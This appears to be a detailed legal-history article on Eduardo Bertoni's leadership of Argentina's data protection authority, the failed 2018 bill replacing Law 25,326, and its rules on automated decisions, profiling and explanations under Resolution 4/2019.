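# Eduardo Bertoni at Argentina's data protection agency and the 2018 bill to replace Law 25,326

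## Argentina's data protection law and Bertoni's appointment, 2000 to 2018

Eduardo Bertoni is an Argentine lawyer who ran his country's data protection authority from 2016 to the end of 2020. He first headed the National Directorate for Personal Data Protection (DNPDP, from its Spanish name), an office of the justice ministry. He then became the first director of the Agency for Access to Public Information (AAIP), which took over the directorate's work in 2017. On 19 September 2018, President Mauricio Macri sent Congress a bill to replace Law 25,326, the Personal Data Protection Law of 2000. The bill grew out of a consultation that Bertoni's directorate had run. Its provisions included rights over automated decisions (decisions about a person based only on automated data processing) and over profiling (automated processing that evaluates or predicts aspects of a person). The bill lapsed,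 and Law 25,326 is still in force.

From 2002 to 2005 Bertoni was Special Rapporteur for Freedom of Expression at the Organization of American States. He later founded CELE, a research centre on freedom of expression and access to information at the University of Palermo in Buenos Aires.

### Habeas data and the law of 2000

Data protection entered Argentina's federal law in 1994, when a constitutional reform added a court action called habeas data to Article 43 of the Constitution. It lets people see the data held about them in public databases, and in private ones that supply reports, and demand that false data be corrected or deleted. Peruzzotti (2024), in *Actualidad en materia de protección de datos personales en Argentina*, traces the idea to provincial precedents and a 1993 congressional bill. Congress passed Law 25,326 on 4 October 2000 to regulate the action and set general rules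 for handling personal data. At the time, no other country in Latin America had a comprehensive law of this kind.

Congreso de la Nación's *Ley 25.326* (2000) gives the holder of a database ten calendar days to answer a person's request for their data, and five working days to correct or delete an entry the person says is wrong. Once either deadline passes, the person can sue. The judge then orders the holder to hand over its data on the claimant, normally within five working days, and may provisionally block an entry that is plainly false or discriminatory. After the holder replies, the claimant has three days to widen the claim to include correction, updating, deletion or confidentiality, and the judge then rules.

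The law requires anyone who processes personal data to obtain the free, express and informed consent of the data subject (the person whom the data are about), in writing or an equivalent form. Exceptions cover state functions, contracts, public sources and simple lists of names, identity numbers and addresses. Databases must be registered with the authority. The law bans sending data to countries without adequate protection, except in a few cases such as judicial cooperation and bank transfers. Unusually, companies also count as data subjects. Only one provision, Article 20, limits official decisions based solely on a computer-made profile. The law does not require anyone to report security breaches or assess risks before processing starts, and it does not expressly cover foreign companies that track people in Argentina from abroad.

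### The European finding and the veto of 2000

On 30 June 2003 the European Commission found that Argentina protected personal data well enough to receive it freely from the European Union. Few countries have such a finding, called an adequacy decision. It allows a company in Madrid to send customer records to Buenos Aires without the special contracts it would need for most other destinations. Argentine businesses valued this as an advantage over competitors elsewhere in the region.

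The Commission had judged Argentina by a 1995 European directive. In April 2016 the EU replaced that directive with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in all member states since 25 May 2018. The GDPR gave people new rights, such as moving their data from one company to another. It required controllers, the people or bodies that decide why and how to process data, to assess risky processing in advance, and it allowed fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. Existing adequacy findings remained in force, but the Commission had to keep them under review and could repeal them. It would now compare Argentina's law, written in 2000, with a much more demanding text. In the message it sent to Congress with the bill, *Mensaje Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2018), the national executive warned that Argentina's status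 could change and gave this as a reason for the reform.

Another, older weakness was that the data protection authority answered to a minister, even though it had to supervise the government's own databases. In 2000 Congress had voted for a control body with functional autonomy, decentralised from the justice ministry, and had set rules for running it. President Fernando de la Rúa vetoed the two paragraphs containing these provisions when he signed the rest of the law on 30 October 2000. In Decree 995/2000, he argued that a decentralised body would raise public spending and that neither the law nor the budgets for 2000 and 2001 provided funds for it. He also preferred a body whose form the executive would choose. A year later he created the DNPDP inside the justice ministry.

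Peruzzotti recounts that the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint advisory body of the EU's data protection authorities, raised doubts about the directorate's independence. In 2018 the Argentine executive acknowledged to Congress that the veto had deprived the authority of autonomy, contrary to international standards, and that Argentina had never corrected this, even after it won the adequacy finding.

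### From the directorate to the agency

The fix came through Law 27,275 on access to public information, which Congress passed on 14 September 2016 (Boletín Oficial, *Decreto 110/2022*, 2022). The law created the AAIP to make government bodies answer citizens' requests for documents. The original Article 19 made the agency a self-governing body with functional autonomy within the national executive, but did not mention data protection (Ministerio Público Fiscal, *Cuaderno 13 Naturaleza jurídica del órgano administrativo art 19 a 29*, 2021).

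Bertoni was then running the DNPDP. *Data Protection and Access to Public Information* (Beccar Varela and Rosati, 2020) dates his service there to 2016 and 2017. The government proposed him as director of the new agency. Under Law 27,275, the executive chooses the director through a public and open selection procedure that includes a hearing. The director serves a five-year term and may serve one more. A press digest for the second half of August reported that the chief of cabinet attended Bertoni's hearing (Gobierno de la Ciudad de Buenos Aires, 2017). Macri appointed him by Decree 685 of 29 August 2017, with the rank of secretary of state (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina, *Proyecto de Declaración*, 2021).

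Less than four weeks later, on 25 September, Macri added data protection to the job through *Decreto 746/2017* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2017), an emergency decree, which has the force of law and which a president can issue without waiting for Congress. Most of the decree dealt with other matters, but Article 11 rewrote Article 19 of the access law so that the AAIP would also enforce Law 25,326, and Article 13 gave it the corresponding power of supervision. *Decreto Nacional 899/2017* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2017) completed the transfer on 3 November by replacing the directorate with the agency in the regulations. Bertoni thus regained the responsibility he had held as a justice ministry official, this time with a fixed term.

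Peruzzotti judges that the move gave the authority more independence and standing, and attributes the move to the European doubts and the fear of losing adequacy. The gain was limited because the same emergency decree placed the AAIP within the office of the chief of cabinet, the minister who coordinates the government, and gave that minister the task of controlling the application of Law 25,326. A presidential decree had restored the autonomy that Congress voted for in 2000, and the 2018 bill would have confirmed the AAIP as the authority in an ordinary statute.

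### Powers under the old law

The transfer changed who enforced Law 25,326 but not the authority's powers, which were broad for making rules and weak for punishing violations. Article 29 of the law lets the authority issue regulations, advise the public, keep the register of databases and act as a complainant in criminal cases. It can require public and private bodies to hand over documents, computer programs and anything else related to their processing of data, but it needs a judge's permission to enter premises or inspect equipment.

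The authority can punish violations with a warning, a fine of between 1,000 and 100,000 pesos, or the suspension or closure of a database. When Congress set those amounts, a peso was worth one US dollar by law. In September 2018 a dollar cost about 40 pesos, so the maximum fine had fallen from $100,000 to roughly $2,500, a trivial sum for a bank or an internet company. The bill would have tied fines to the minimum wage so that inflation could not erode them again. Law 25,326 also had no detailed procedure for complaints to the authority, which pushed people towards the courts.

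The record under both institutions is consistent with these powers. Peruzzotti lists many rules, including a 2016 regulation on international transfers and a 2018 resolution on data security, both from Bertoni's tenure. He also reports a long-standing criticism that the authority had sanctioned few offenders since its creation. Court rulings were also scarce, except in disputes over credit reports.

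### How the government prepared the bill

The DNPDP began work on a new law more than a year before the AAIP took over. It held its consultation under "Justicia 2020", a justice ministry programme that let citizens and institutions help draw up policy in meetings and on an online platform. The meetings ran from August to November 2016. The directorate described its method as "first listen and then write". In a compilation dated 15 December, available from Gobierno de Argentina, it counted more than thirty meetings and set out the contributions by subject.

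Almost all participants wanted reform. The marketing sector, the exception, saw no need for substantial change but would accept a new law if Argentina kept its adequacy status. Participants disagreed about how far reform should go. One compared Law 25,326 to a bicycle that could not be made to fly by adding wings, and said the times called for a jet. Others preferred a partial reform that would put fewer of the country's existing recognitions at risk. Participants widely agreed on moving towards the GDPR, though some warned that Europe had not yet applied it and that parts of it, such as data portability, were untested.

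Several of the majority views reappear in the bill, which dropped the general register of databases, excluded companies from protection and accepted tacit consent for non-sensitive data. Everyone who discussed the authority wanted it to have more capacity. To strengthen its autonomy, participants proposed restoring the two paragraphs that De la Rúa had vetoed. They also discussed making a single body responsible for both data protection and access to information, as Macri did the following year.

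Automated decisions attracted much less interest. The compilation's chapter on the rights of data subjects has headings for deletion and portability but none for automated decisions. Participants discussed "big data" but generally did not press for the new law to deal with it. The bill's rights on automated decisions therefore seem to come more from the GDPR than from local demand.

The government then opened a draft to public comment in early 2017. According to the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, the drafters took account of the GDPR and of two Council of Europe treaties, Convention 108 on data protection and the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. They also looked at the data protection laws of Mexico, Peru, Colombia and Canada, at the standards of the Ibero-American network of data protection authorities, and at a report by the Inter-American Juridical Committee, the legal advisory body of the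 Organization of American States.

The draft changed before it reached Congress. The digital rights organisation Access Now examined an earlier version in *Proyecto de Ley de Protección de Datos Personales en Argentina*. That version would have set up a separate National Agency for Personal Data Protection, with a director whom the president would appoint for four years. The bill of September 2018 named the AAIP instead.

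Bertoni's personal part in this is easy to overstate. The executive credited the DNPDP with compiling the contributions and with "technical collaboration" on the draft, and named no individual author. In December 2016 the directorate had described a larger role for itself, writing that it was ready to begin developing the draft and that the executive would then decide whether to send a bill to Congress. Access Now attributed the 2017 draft to the AAIP, but this is very unlikely to be right for the text that went out for comment early that year, months before the agency had a director or any role in data protection. The message to Congress was signed by Marcos Peña, Macri's chief of cabinet, on 18 September 2018 and by Macri the next morning.

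The two accounts of the consultation also differ in tone. The executive described a two-stage process involving companies, academics and civil society from Argentina and abroad, and said it had considered their comments. Access Now acknowledged that consultation had led to changes in the first draft. But it complained that specialists and civil society organisations had taken little part, that those who did came mostly from the city of Buenos Aires, and that outsiders did not know what influence lobbyists had had.

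The directorate's own list of participants gives the complaint some support. It names 18 companies and business associations, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and the Argentine online marketplace MercadoLibre, along with seven civil society organisations and 13 academics and other individuals. The list does not give locations, and people in the provinces could use the online platform, so the list neither confirms nor refutes the point about Buenos Aires. The complaint is stronger on lobbying, because the directorate chose not to attribute comments to the people and organisations that made them. Readers of the compilation can learn that "many" participants wanted looser rules on consent, but not whether those participants were companies.

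## What the 2018 bill said about automated decisions and profiling

The bill had 95 articles. Its main change was to replace database registration with accountability. Controllers would have had to take suitable measures to comply and be able to prove this to the AAIP. Article 11 listed the legal grounds for processing data and added the "legitimate interests" of the controller or a third party, provided that the data subject's interests or rights did not outweigh them. The bill also covered foreign companies that sold to people in Argentina or tracked their behaviour. The new rules would have taken effect two years after publication, and the old law would have stayed in force until then.

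In its message to Congress, the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional defended the main change by arguing that registration had proved of little use and that many controllers had not complied properly. It gave no reasons for Article 32, the rule on automated decisions. The message covers the rights of data subjects one by one, from access in Article 27 to deletion in Article 31, then skips to portability in Article 33. The wording of Article 32 is therefore the only guide to what the government intended.

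### A loan refusal under the law of 2000

Suppose a woman applies for a loan on the website of a private lender in Buenos Aires. The lender's software takes her answers, obtains a credit bureau report, calculates a score and refuses her within seconds, without any employee seeing the application.

Under Law 25,326, the lender must tell her before she fills in the form why it wants the data, who may receive them and what happens if she declines to answer. After the lender turns her down, the law also lets her ask for her whole record, free of codes and with its terms explained. She can ask the credit bureau for any information or evaluation of her that it passed on in the previous six months. If the bureau still lists a debt that she never had, she can demand a correction and sue if she does not get one.

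If every entry is correct, these rights do little more to help her. The law does not expressly entitle her to the formula or to the reasons for the refusal. Habeas data does not let her challenge a bad decision if the data behind it is accurate. She might use other statutes, such as the 1988 anti-discrimination law, but she would then need evidence of how the software works.

Article 20 does not help her either, because it binds only courts and the public administration. Under the official text from the Congreso de la Nación, judicial decisions and administrative acts that assess human conduct "may not have as their sole basis the result of computerised processing" that defines a person's profile or personality. Any act that breaks this rule is void and cannot be cured later.

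### The right to object in Article 32

Article 32 of the bill would have let a person object to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if it had harmful legal effects on them or significantly affected them in a negative way. This right would not have applied if the decision was necessary to make or perform a contract between the person and the data controller, if a law authorised it, or if the person had expressly consented. In the cases of contract and consent, the controller would have had to take "adequate measures" to protect the person's rights.

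The model was clearly Article 22 of the GDPR, but the drafters changed it in ways that mostly favour the controller.

| | Law 25,326, Article 20 | 2018 bill, Article 32 | GDPR, Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Courts and public administration | Public and private controllers | Public and private controllers |
| Decisions covered | Assessments of human conduct whose sole basis is a computer-made profile | Decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling | Same as the bill |
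| Effects that count | No test of effects | Harmful legal effects, or a significant negative effect | Any legal effect, or a similarly significant effect |
| Type of rule | Prohibition | Right to object | Right "not to be subject" to the decision, which the EU's Court of Justice treats as a prohibition |
| Exceptions | None | Contract, authorisation by law, express consent | Contract, authorisation by a law that contains safeguards, explicit consent; stricter limits for sensitive data |
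| Safeguards | The act is void | For contract and consent, "adequate measures", with no list; for authorisation by law, none | For contract and consent, at least human intervention and the chance to give one's view and contest the decision; for authorisation by law, safeguards in that law |

The refusal of a loan would probably have met the test of effects. It hardly changes the applicant's legal position, since she has no contract before or after it, but it plainly affects her negatively. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The word "negative" would have mattered more if the software had approved the loan at a very high interest rate, because the lender could then have argued that the decision benefited her.

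The bill gave people a right to object to these decisions, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits them in principle, whether or not anyone complains, as the Court of Justice held in its December 2023 SCHUFA judgment on a German credit bureau. Under the bill, a lender could have run its software on every applicant and waited for objections. Most applicants would have learned that they had something to object to only when they were refused. The bill's Article 32 does not specify what the lender must do after an objection. Article 30, on objections to processing in general, at least requires the controller to stop unless it has overriding legitimate grounds.

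The lender could then have invoked an exception by arguing that it could not offer small loans online without automatic scoring, so the decision was necessary to make the contract. The applicant could have replied that a person could have assessed her application and that software was only cheaper. The bill did not define "necessary", so either argument might have succeeded. The lender could also have relied on consent by putting a consent box on the application form. It would have had to prove that her consent was free and informed, and she could have withdrawn it later, though not retroactively.

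If either exception applied, the only protection left for someone refused a loan by software would have been the "adequate measures". The GDPR guarantees human review in this situation. The bill included no explicit right to human review, or even to be heard, which is the article's most serious gap for such an applicant. The AAIP could have added such a right by regulation, since Article 70 let it issue rules, but until then a lender could have claimed that an email address for complaints was adequate.

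The bill also doesn't define profiling or automated decisions, although Article 2 defines other terms, including biometric data, genetic data and security incidents. The closest it comes is a passing phrase in Article 40 about evaluating "personal aspects". The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects, including a person's economic situation and reliability, which clearly covers a credit score. The bill also has no test for whether a decision is "solely" automated, so a lender could have asked an employee to click "confirm" on each refusal and claimed that a human had decided. European guidance rejects this tactic and requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the result.

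Credit bureaus raise a further problem because the bureau calculates the score but someone else refuses the loan. The Asociación por los Derechos Civiles (ADC), an Argentine civil rights organisation, addressed credit scoring in its *Comentarios acerca del anteproyecto de ley de protección de datos personales* (2017), which it sent to the DNPDP. The draft at that time already contained the rule on automated decisions as Article 32, but it regulated credit reporting among its "special cases". ADC feared that companwould read the special rules as displacing the general protection, and asked for a clear statement that Article 32 also covered credit reporting. The final bill moved credit reporting to its own chapter but did not add that statement. Nothing in the chapter excludes Article 32, so the better reading is that it applied. A bureau could still have argued that it makes no decisions.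 In Europe, the SCHUFA judgment ruled out that argument by treating the score itself as the decision when the lender draws strongly on it.

Access Now was more satisfied with the right to object. In its analysis of an earlier draft, it listed this among the rights that keep users in control of their information and did not examine the exceptions. Privacy International welcomed the bill's main aim in its *Submission on Argentina's Draft Law on the Protection of Personal Data, 2018* (2018) but called for changes to strengthen the bill.

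### What the applicant could find out

A right to object is of little use to people who do not know that a decision about them is automated. Article 15 lists what a controller must tell people before it collects their data: its identity and purposes, any planned transfers, whether they have to answer, and how to exercise their rights or complain. The list does not include automated decisions, which the GDPR requires controllers to disclose at this stage. The applicant could have read a complete and lawful privacy notice without learning that no human would see her form.

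She would have had to make an access request to get an explanation. Under Article 28(h), the lender's reply had to disclose any automated decisions, including profiling, and give "significant information on the logic applied". The text of Law 25,326 has no equivalent, but the AAIP soon interpreted the law as including a duty to explain, in Resolution 4/2019. The lender would have had ten working days to answer, slightly longer than under the old law. Unlike the GDPR, the bill did not require the lender to explain the significance and likely consequences of the processing.

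It is uncertain how much the lender would have had to reveal. "Logic" might mean a general description, such as that the software weighs income, debts and payment history. It might also mean the reasons this applicant was rejected, which she would need to contest the result or improve her chances next time. Europe had the same dispute until February 2025, when the Court of Justice ruled in a case about Dun & Bradstreet that people can demand an explanation of how the system used their own data to reach the result.

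The bill also gave the lender grounds to withhold information about the logic of a decision, since disclosure could not affect the controller's intellectual property. The GDPR's preamble contains a similar exception for trade secrets and intellectual property, but that exception must not lead to a refusal of all information. The bill had no such limit. Read literally, its exception protected only the controller's own rights, so a lender that used another company's software would have had a weaker claim.

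The other obstacle was Article 35, which treated a request as an abuse of rights if it placed an unreasonable technical or financial burden on the controller. ADC had asked the drafters to delete this ground or limit it to people who knew their request was unreasonable, since someone acting in good faith cannot know what an answer will cost. The drafters kept it. A lender could have argued that its scoring model was too complicated to explain, so the article might have protected the most opaque systems most.

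Article 63 was simpler and probably more useful. Anyone who denied a person credit, a job, a service or another contract based on a credit report would have had to say so, name the company that supplied the report and provide a copy, all without being asked. The rule would have applied whether a machine or a person made the decision. *GDPR matchup Argentina's draft data protection act*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, listed this duty among the bill's changes to credit reporting. The bill would also have let people ask what had been reported about them over twelve months instead of six, and where the information came from.

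The applicant could have used the report to spot a wrong debt at once. But a credit report shows only what the bureau sent, not how much weight the lender gave it. If the lender had relied only on its own records, or on the time of day she applied, Article 63 would not have required it to tell her anything.

### Checks before the software runs

The bill's strictest rules on algorithms did not depend on the applicant. Article 40(a) required a controller to carry out an impact assessment before beginning any systematic and exhaustive evaluation of people that relied on automated processing, such as profiling, and led to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. These conditions were broader than those of Article 32 because the effects did not have to be harmful and the decision did not have to be solely automated. A lender therefore could not have avoided the assessment by having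 an employee confirm each refusal.

Article 41 would have required the lender to describe the processing and its purpose, judge whether it was necessary and proportionate, evaluate the risks to data subjects and set out measures to address those risks. If the assessment showed a high risk, Article 42 would have required the lender to inform the AAIP before starting. The AAIP could then have opened an investigation if it thought the plan might break the law.

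Article 42 would have required the lender to report to the AAIP, but not to obtain its permission. The bill set no waiting period and no deadline for the AAIP to respond, whereas under the GDPR the authority normally has eight weeks to give written advice if it believes the processing would infringe the regulation. The lender would also have assessed the level of risk itself, and would not have had to report if it judged the risk low enough. The bill gave the applicant no right to see the assessment and did not require the lender to publish it.

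In its message, the government described the impact assessment as a limited duty for high-risk processing, and gave the large-scale processing of sensitive data as its example, not automated decisions. ADC welcomed impact assessments as a way to prevent harm. It asked that the law make them compulsory for biometric technology and explain what "large scale" meant, but the final text did neither.

### Profiling without consent

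Article 68 allowed companies to build profiles for advertising and direct sales without consent. Companies could sort people by consumption habits, preferences and behaviour, as long as they identified people only as members of generic groups and added only the individual data needed to make an offer. Health data had stricter rules. After refusing the applicant, the lender might have placed her in a group of people with few options and sent her advertisements for more expensive credit.

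Article 27 of Law 25,326 appears stricter. It allows such profiles only if the data come from publicly accessible documents, were provided by the people themselves or were obtained with their consent. But the 2001 decree implementing the law already contained the permission for generic groups, so the bill mainly moved an existing rule into the statute. This fits the message's explanation that the chapter broadly followed existing legislation. The bill weakened one protection. Under the old law, people can have their names removed from advertising databases at any time. Under the bill, they would have had to use the general right to object, which a controller could defeat by showing overriding legitimate grounds. The GDPR allows no such defence for direct marketing.

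ADC urged the directorate to rethink this part of the draft. It argued that the text ignored how online advertising used tracking cookies to build detailed profiles of individual users. It also pointed out that the GDPR has no separate regime for advertising databases, and wanted the drafters to bring advertising and credit reporting under the articles on consent and automated decisions. This criticism seems right, because a rule about generic groups suits a mailing list of households in a wealthy district but is a poor fit for a system that chooses an advertisement for one person.

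Article 11 could also have permitted profiling, because it made it lawful to process data from sources of "unrestricted public access". Access Now warned that these sources might include public posts on Facebook and Twitter. ADC proposed requiring consent whenever a company used such sources for profiling or surveillance. The bill limited credit bureaus to financial data about solvency and credit, but it did not expressly place the same limit on lenders that scored applicants themselves. Such a lender could therefore have used applicants' public posts in its software, and Article 63 would not have applied because no credit report was involved.

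Access Now also objected to the "legitimate interests" ground, because companies would weigh their own interests against their users' rights, possibly without the users knowing. It proposed a duty to notify people before any such processing. The final Article 15 partly met this proposal by requiring notice before collection in every case, without the exemption for "disproportionate effort" that ADC had criticised in the draft. But it did not require companies to tell people that they were relying on legitimate interests.

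### Complaints, courts and fines

If the lender ignored the applicant's objection or gave a poor answer, she could have complained to the AAIP or gone to court. The AAIP would have heard the lender, taken evidence and perhaps sought a settlement. If it found for her, it could have ordered the lender to respect her right. It would have had no fixed deadline for deciding.

The way to court was a habeas data action, which Article 80 expressly allowed for objections under Article 32. The old law does not mention such objections. In court, the lender could not have relied on confidentiality in general. If it invoked an exception in the law, such as the one for intellectual property, it would have had to prove that the exception applied, and the judge could have examined the material in private. This would have made the action a stronger tool than the access request. The article on judgments is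 less promising because it lists only blocking, deleting, correcting or updating information. It does not mention ordering a new decision, though a judge might have inferred that power from the right to object.

A scoring system can harm thousands of people in the same way, and few of them will sue over one small loan. ADC therefore wanted the ombudsman and non-governmental organisations to be able to bring collective cases. The bill gave this power only to the AAIP, and only for widespread violations.

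Article 77 set a maximum fine for private offenders of 500 monthly minimum wages, which in September 2018 came to 5.35 million pesos, or about $134,000. This was more than fifty times the old maximum. The government argued that the existing fines were too low for violations of fundamental rights such as privacy. Access Now replied that large companies might still find it cheaper to pay than to comply. Both were right. A fine that would hurt a small lender matters little to a multinational, and the bill's ceiling, unlike the GDPR's, did not rise with turnover. The AAIP's power to suspend an offender's data processing for up to six months would have been a greater threat to a company that lends through software.

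### Decisions by the state

Suppose an applicant seeks a subsidised loan from a public agency, whose software labels her unreliable and rejects her. If the decision is an administrative act based only on that profile, Article 20 of Law 25,326 makes it void. She does not have to object first, and the agency cannot rely on her consent or any other exception in the article.

The bill would have repealed this rule and left her with Article 32. That article was broader in one respect, because it covered any solely automated decision with the required effects, even one that involved no personality profile or judgement of conduct. But she would have lost the right altogether if a law authorised the decision. The GDPR has the same exception but requires the authorising law to protect the people affected. The bill had no such requirement, and its duty to take "adequate measures" did not extend to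 decisions authorised by law. The bill also did not specify whether the law had to mention automated decisions or whether a general power to grant loans was enough. If a general power was enough, the exception would have covered much of what the state does.

Article 36 also allowed public bodies to deny data subjects their rights, including the right to object to automated decisions, on grounds of national defence, public order and security, or the rights of third parties. Access Now criticised these grounds as broader and vaguer than those in the GDPR, and considered them especially dangerous in Latin America, where it said governments tend to interpret national security broadly.

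The applicant would still have had some protection outside the bill, because Argentina's administrative procedure law requires every administrative act to rest on facts and law and to state its reasons. She could have challenged a rejection that gave none. The bill's rules on impact assessments also applied to public bodies. But under Article 78 the AAIP could not have fined the agency or even issued a formal warning. It could only have referred the case to the authority responsible for investigating.

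## How Bertoni applied data protection to algorithms, 2018 to 2020

While the bill was pending in Congress, Bertoni had to work with Law 25,326. He argued that the law already covered artificial intelligence (AI), because AI relies on personal data. He also used the AAIP's regulatory power to derive a right to an explanation from the old text.

### The argument of June 2019

La Nación, a newspaper, published Bertoni's column *Proteger los Datos Personales* on 3 June 2019. Bertoni (2019) complained that public debate about AI centred on whether machines should "think", make decisions about people's lives or take their jobs, and paid little attention to personal data. He observed that some people use "AI" to mean the mass collection of data, while others mean the algorithms that turn input data into output, or the way machines learn from everyday events and then make decisions. He did not choose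 between these meanings because he thought AI and personal data were closely linked in all of them. For that reason, he argued, data protection authorities were already working on AI, and anyone who used personal data in it had to follow ethical guidelines and the laws in force.

The weak step in Bertoni's argument is the claim about every meaning of AI. A program that learns to forecast rain collects data, runs algorithms and improves with experience, but it may use no personal data. Bertoni did not need so broad a premise, because his conclusion holds for any system that processes personal data, including most software that scores borrowers, screens job applicants or recognises faces. His conclusion also allowed a regulator to act without first defining AI or waiting for Congress to pass a law on it.

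However, the old law gave a refused borrower no express right to an explanation, so showing that it applied did not get her far.

### The declaration, the treaty and the national plan

Bertoni cited the Declaration on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence to show that regulators elsewhere shared his view. The international conference of data protection commissioners had approved it in October 2018. The AAIP co-sponsored the declaration and had joined the working group that drafted it. Bertoni highlighted its principle that developers should consider ethics from the start of a system's development, build privacy into the design and make the protective settings the default.

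He also cited guidelines on AI that the consultative committee of Convention 108 approved in early 2019. In his summary, developers must account for the algorithms they use, and supervisory authorities need enough resources to monitor them. Bertoni presented membership of the treaty as a way for Argentina to have a voice in such discussions. But the guidelines had already been approved when the treaty entered into force for Argentina on 1 June 2019, two days before his column. The committee had discussed the draft with its expert, Alessandro Mantelero of the Politecnico di Torino, in November 2018, when Argentina was still an observer. The Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2018) of that meeting records a contribution by Bertoni, but on privacy in the inter-American human rights system.

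Argentina gained more influence when the committee elected Bertoni to its bureau at its 39th plenary meeting, scheduled for November 2019. According to the AAIP's *Presence in global data protection agenda*, the bureau prepares opinions, reviews the agenda of plenary meetings and appoints experts. Bertoni also expected the treaty to bring a more immediate benefit, the cooperation of foreign authorities when the AAIP investigated companies based outside Argentina.

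In Argentina, the government's science and technology planning secretariat invited the AAIP to meetings it was coordinating on a national AI plan. Bertoni wanted the plan to make clear that existing data protection law applied whatever technology was involved. The agency could argue for this at the meetings but could not require it.

### Resolution 4/2019

The column left out the best domestic example, a resolution Bertoni had signed in January 2019 that set out how controllers should apply Law 25,326 to automated decisions, among other subjects. Public and private bodies had asked the agency for guidance on interpreting the law. The resolution's title refers only to "guiding criteria" and "best practices", but Article 1 of the AAIP's *Resolución 4/2019* (2019) makes the criteria compulsory for everyone subject to the law.

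Criterion 2 of the annex, the AAIP's *Criterios orientadores e indicadores de mejores prácticas* (2019), covers solely automated decisions that have harmful legal effects on the data subject or a significant negative effect. If the data subject asks, the controller must give "an explanation of the logic applied in that decision". Article 32 of the pending bill uses the same test for which decisions are covered.

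The criterion does not specify what the explanation must contain, and does not mention source code, the weight of each factor or the data the software used. But the words "in that decision" favour the applicant. A lender that replied only that its software considers income and debts would have described its system in general, but arguably would not have explained why it refused her. The criterion also lacks the exception for the controller's intellectual property that the bill would have introduced.

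The AAIP treated the explanation as part of the existing right of access, so the ordinary rules on access requests should apply. A person can make a free request every six months, or sooner with a legitimate reason.

The AAIP based the duty to explain automated decisions on Article 15(1) of Law 25,326, but that article is narrower. It requires controllers to explain the terms used in a person's record. If a bank's file on a customer contains the entry "risk R4", the bank plainly has to say what R4 means. The article does not as clearly require the bank to explain how its software arrived at R4 and why this led to a refusal. The agency justified its broader reading on the grounds that technology had made automated processing possible and that this could create risks for people. That is a good reason to want such a duty, but a court could still find that Congress had not imposed one.

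The AAIP could not go much further, because an agency's resolution ranks below a statute. It can interpret a right that Congress has created but cannot add a new one. Bertoni could not use it to give people a right to object to automated decisions, guarantee human review or raise the maximum fines in the law. He had put into effect early the part of the bill that let people ask for an explanation, but the right to object still depended on Congress passing the bill. A borrower rejected by a lender's software could now find out why, but the lender had no duty to reconsider.

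Convention 108+, the modernised treaty, contains a stronger right. *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making*, a guide by the law firm Baker McKenzie, summarises it as a right not to be subject to a harmful, solely automated decision that ignores the person's views. Argentina ratified the treaty in April 2023, more than two years after Bertoni left the agency.

Lawyers still treat the duty to explain as current. Baker McKenzie listed it among Argentina's legal requirements in December 2024, and JURIST's *Why Argentina’s Pioneering Privacy Law Is Now Playing Defense Against AI* (2025) also cited it. The resolution's Criterion 4 treated biometric data, such as the measurements that identify a face, as sensitive only if they could reveal additional information that might lead to discrimination, such as ethnic origin or health. The AAIP changed this position in December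 2022 with Resolution 255/2022. According to Linklaters' *Data Protected Argentina*, a guide updated in May 2026, biometric data now expressly belong to the sensitive category.

### Investigations, fines and the survey

The AAIP did little to enforce the new duty. Baker McKenzie reported in December 2024 that the agency had taken no enforcement action on AI, automated decisions or profiling, including during Bertoni's time there. The agency's best-known sanction against an internet company concerned older obligations. On 6 June 2019 it fined Yahoo's Argentine subsidiary 105,000 pesos for failing to report changes to its registered databases and 80,000 pesos for poor security, roughly $4,000 in total. In September, apparently referring to this case, Bertoni wrote that a sanction against a major global internet provider would have seemed unthinkable a few years earlier.

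In 2020, Bertoni's last year, the AAIP imposed far larger total penalties for unwanted telephone marketing than for violations of Law 25,326. According to Marval's *Argentina's Data Protection Authority publishes its 2020 Annual Report* (2021), a law firm's summary, the agency opened 275 files on data protection complaints and imposed 13 penalties totaling 1.2 million pesos. Its penalties under the separate law against unwanted telephone marketing totaled 93 million pesos, about $1 million.

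The AAIP sometimes investigated without a complaint. An earlier annual report, covered in IAPP's *Argentina's DPA publishes annual management report*, listed four investigations of public agencies and eight inspections of banking companies. In 2020 the AAIP carried out ten investigations on its own initiative, including one into CuidAR, the federal government's COVID-19 app. Marval's summary doesn't include the outcome of that investigation. The agency also issued guidance on location tracking and temperature checks during the pandemic, and approved a new inspection procedure.

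The AAIP's main preventive measure was a guide to impact assessments, which it prepared with Uruguay's data protection authority and approved in 2020. But the agency could only recommend these assessments, and Argentine law still did not require them in May 2026.

Low public awareness was another obstacle. A survey in April and June 2019 found that 34 percent of people knew of their right to data protection and 22 percent knew how to complain about a violation, although almost 90 percent considered the right important. Bertoni reported these results in La Nación on 2 September and admitted that people cannot fully exercise a right they do not know they have. He promised clearer guides, posters and leaflets in public offices, and social media campaigns. Low awareness was an especially serious problem for Criterion 2, because a controller has to explain an automated decision only if somebody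 asks. The survey covered data protection in general, and presumably even fewer people knew about the resolution, which was only a few months old.

### Facial recognition in Buenos Aires

In 2019 the city of Buenos Aires began to scan live camera images for the faces of fugitives. The system became a focus of the digital rights debate, and ADC asked the city government how it worked. In the answers reproduced in ADC's *#ConMiCaraNo* (2019), officials said that they had run tests to keep the error rate as low as possible, that the system compared faces only with those of people on the national register of fugitives, and that the city destroyed the record after an identification.

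Evidence in a later court case contradicted part of this account. According to a description of the findings quoted in Canal Abierto's *Revés judicial para el Gran Hermano porteño* (2023), the city had obtained biometric data on several million people, although the register held about 40,000. An expert examination also found that the city had added thousands of people to the system who were not on the register. In 2019 the police held a man for almost a week after a mistaken identification, according to Clarín's *Reconocimiento facial* (2026).

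Resolution 4/2019 gave the city some arguments. Under Criterion 4, a face template was not automatically sensitive, so the law's strict limits on sensitive data did not automatically apply. Criterion 5 let public bodies share personal data without consent if the sender had obtained the data through its duties, the recipient needed them for its own duties, and the data did not exceed what was necessary. It is hard to see how sharing data on millions of people to find 40,000 could meet the last condition.

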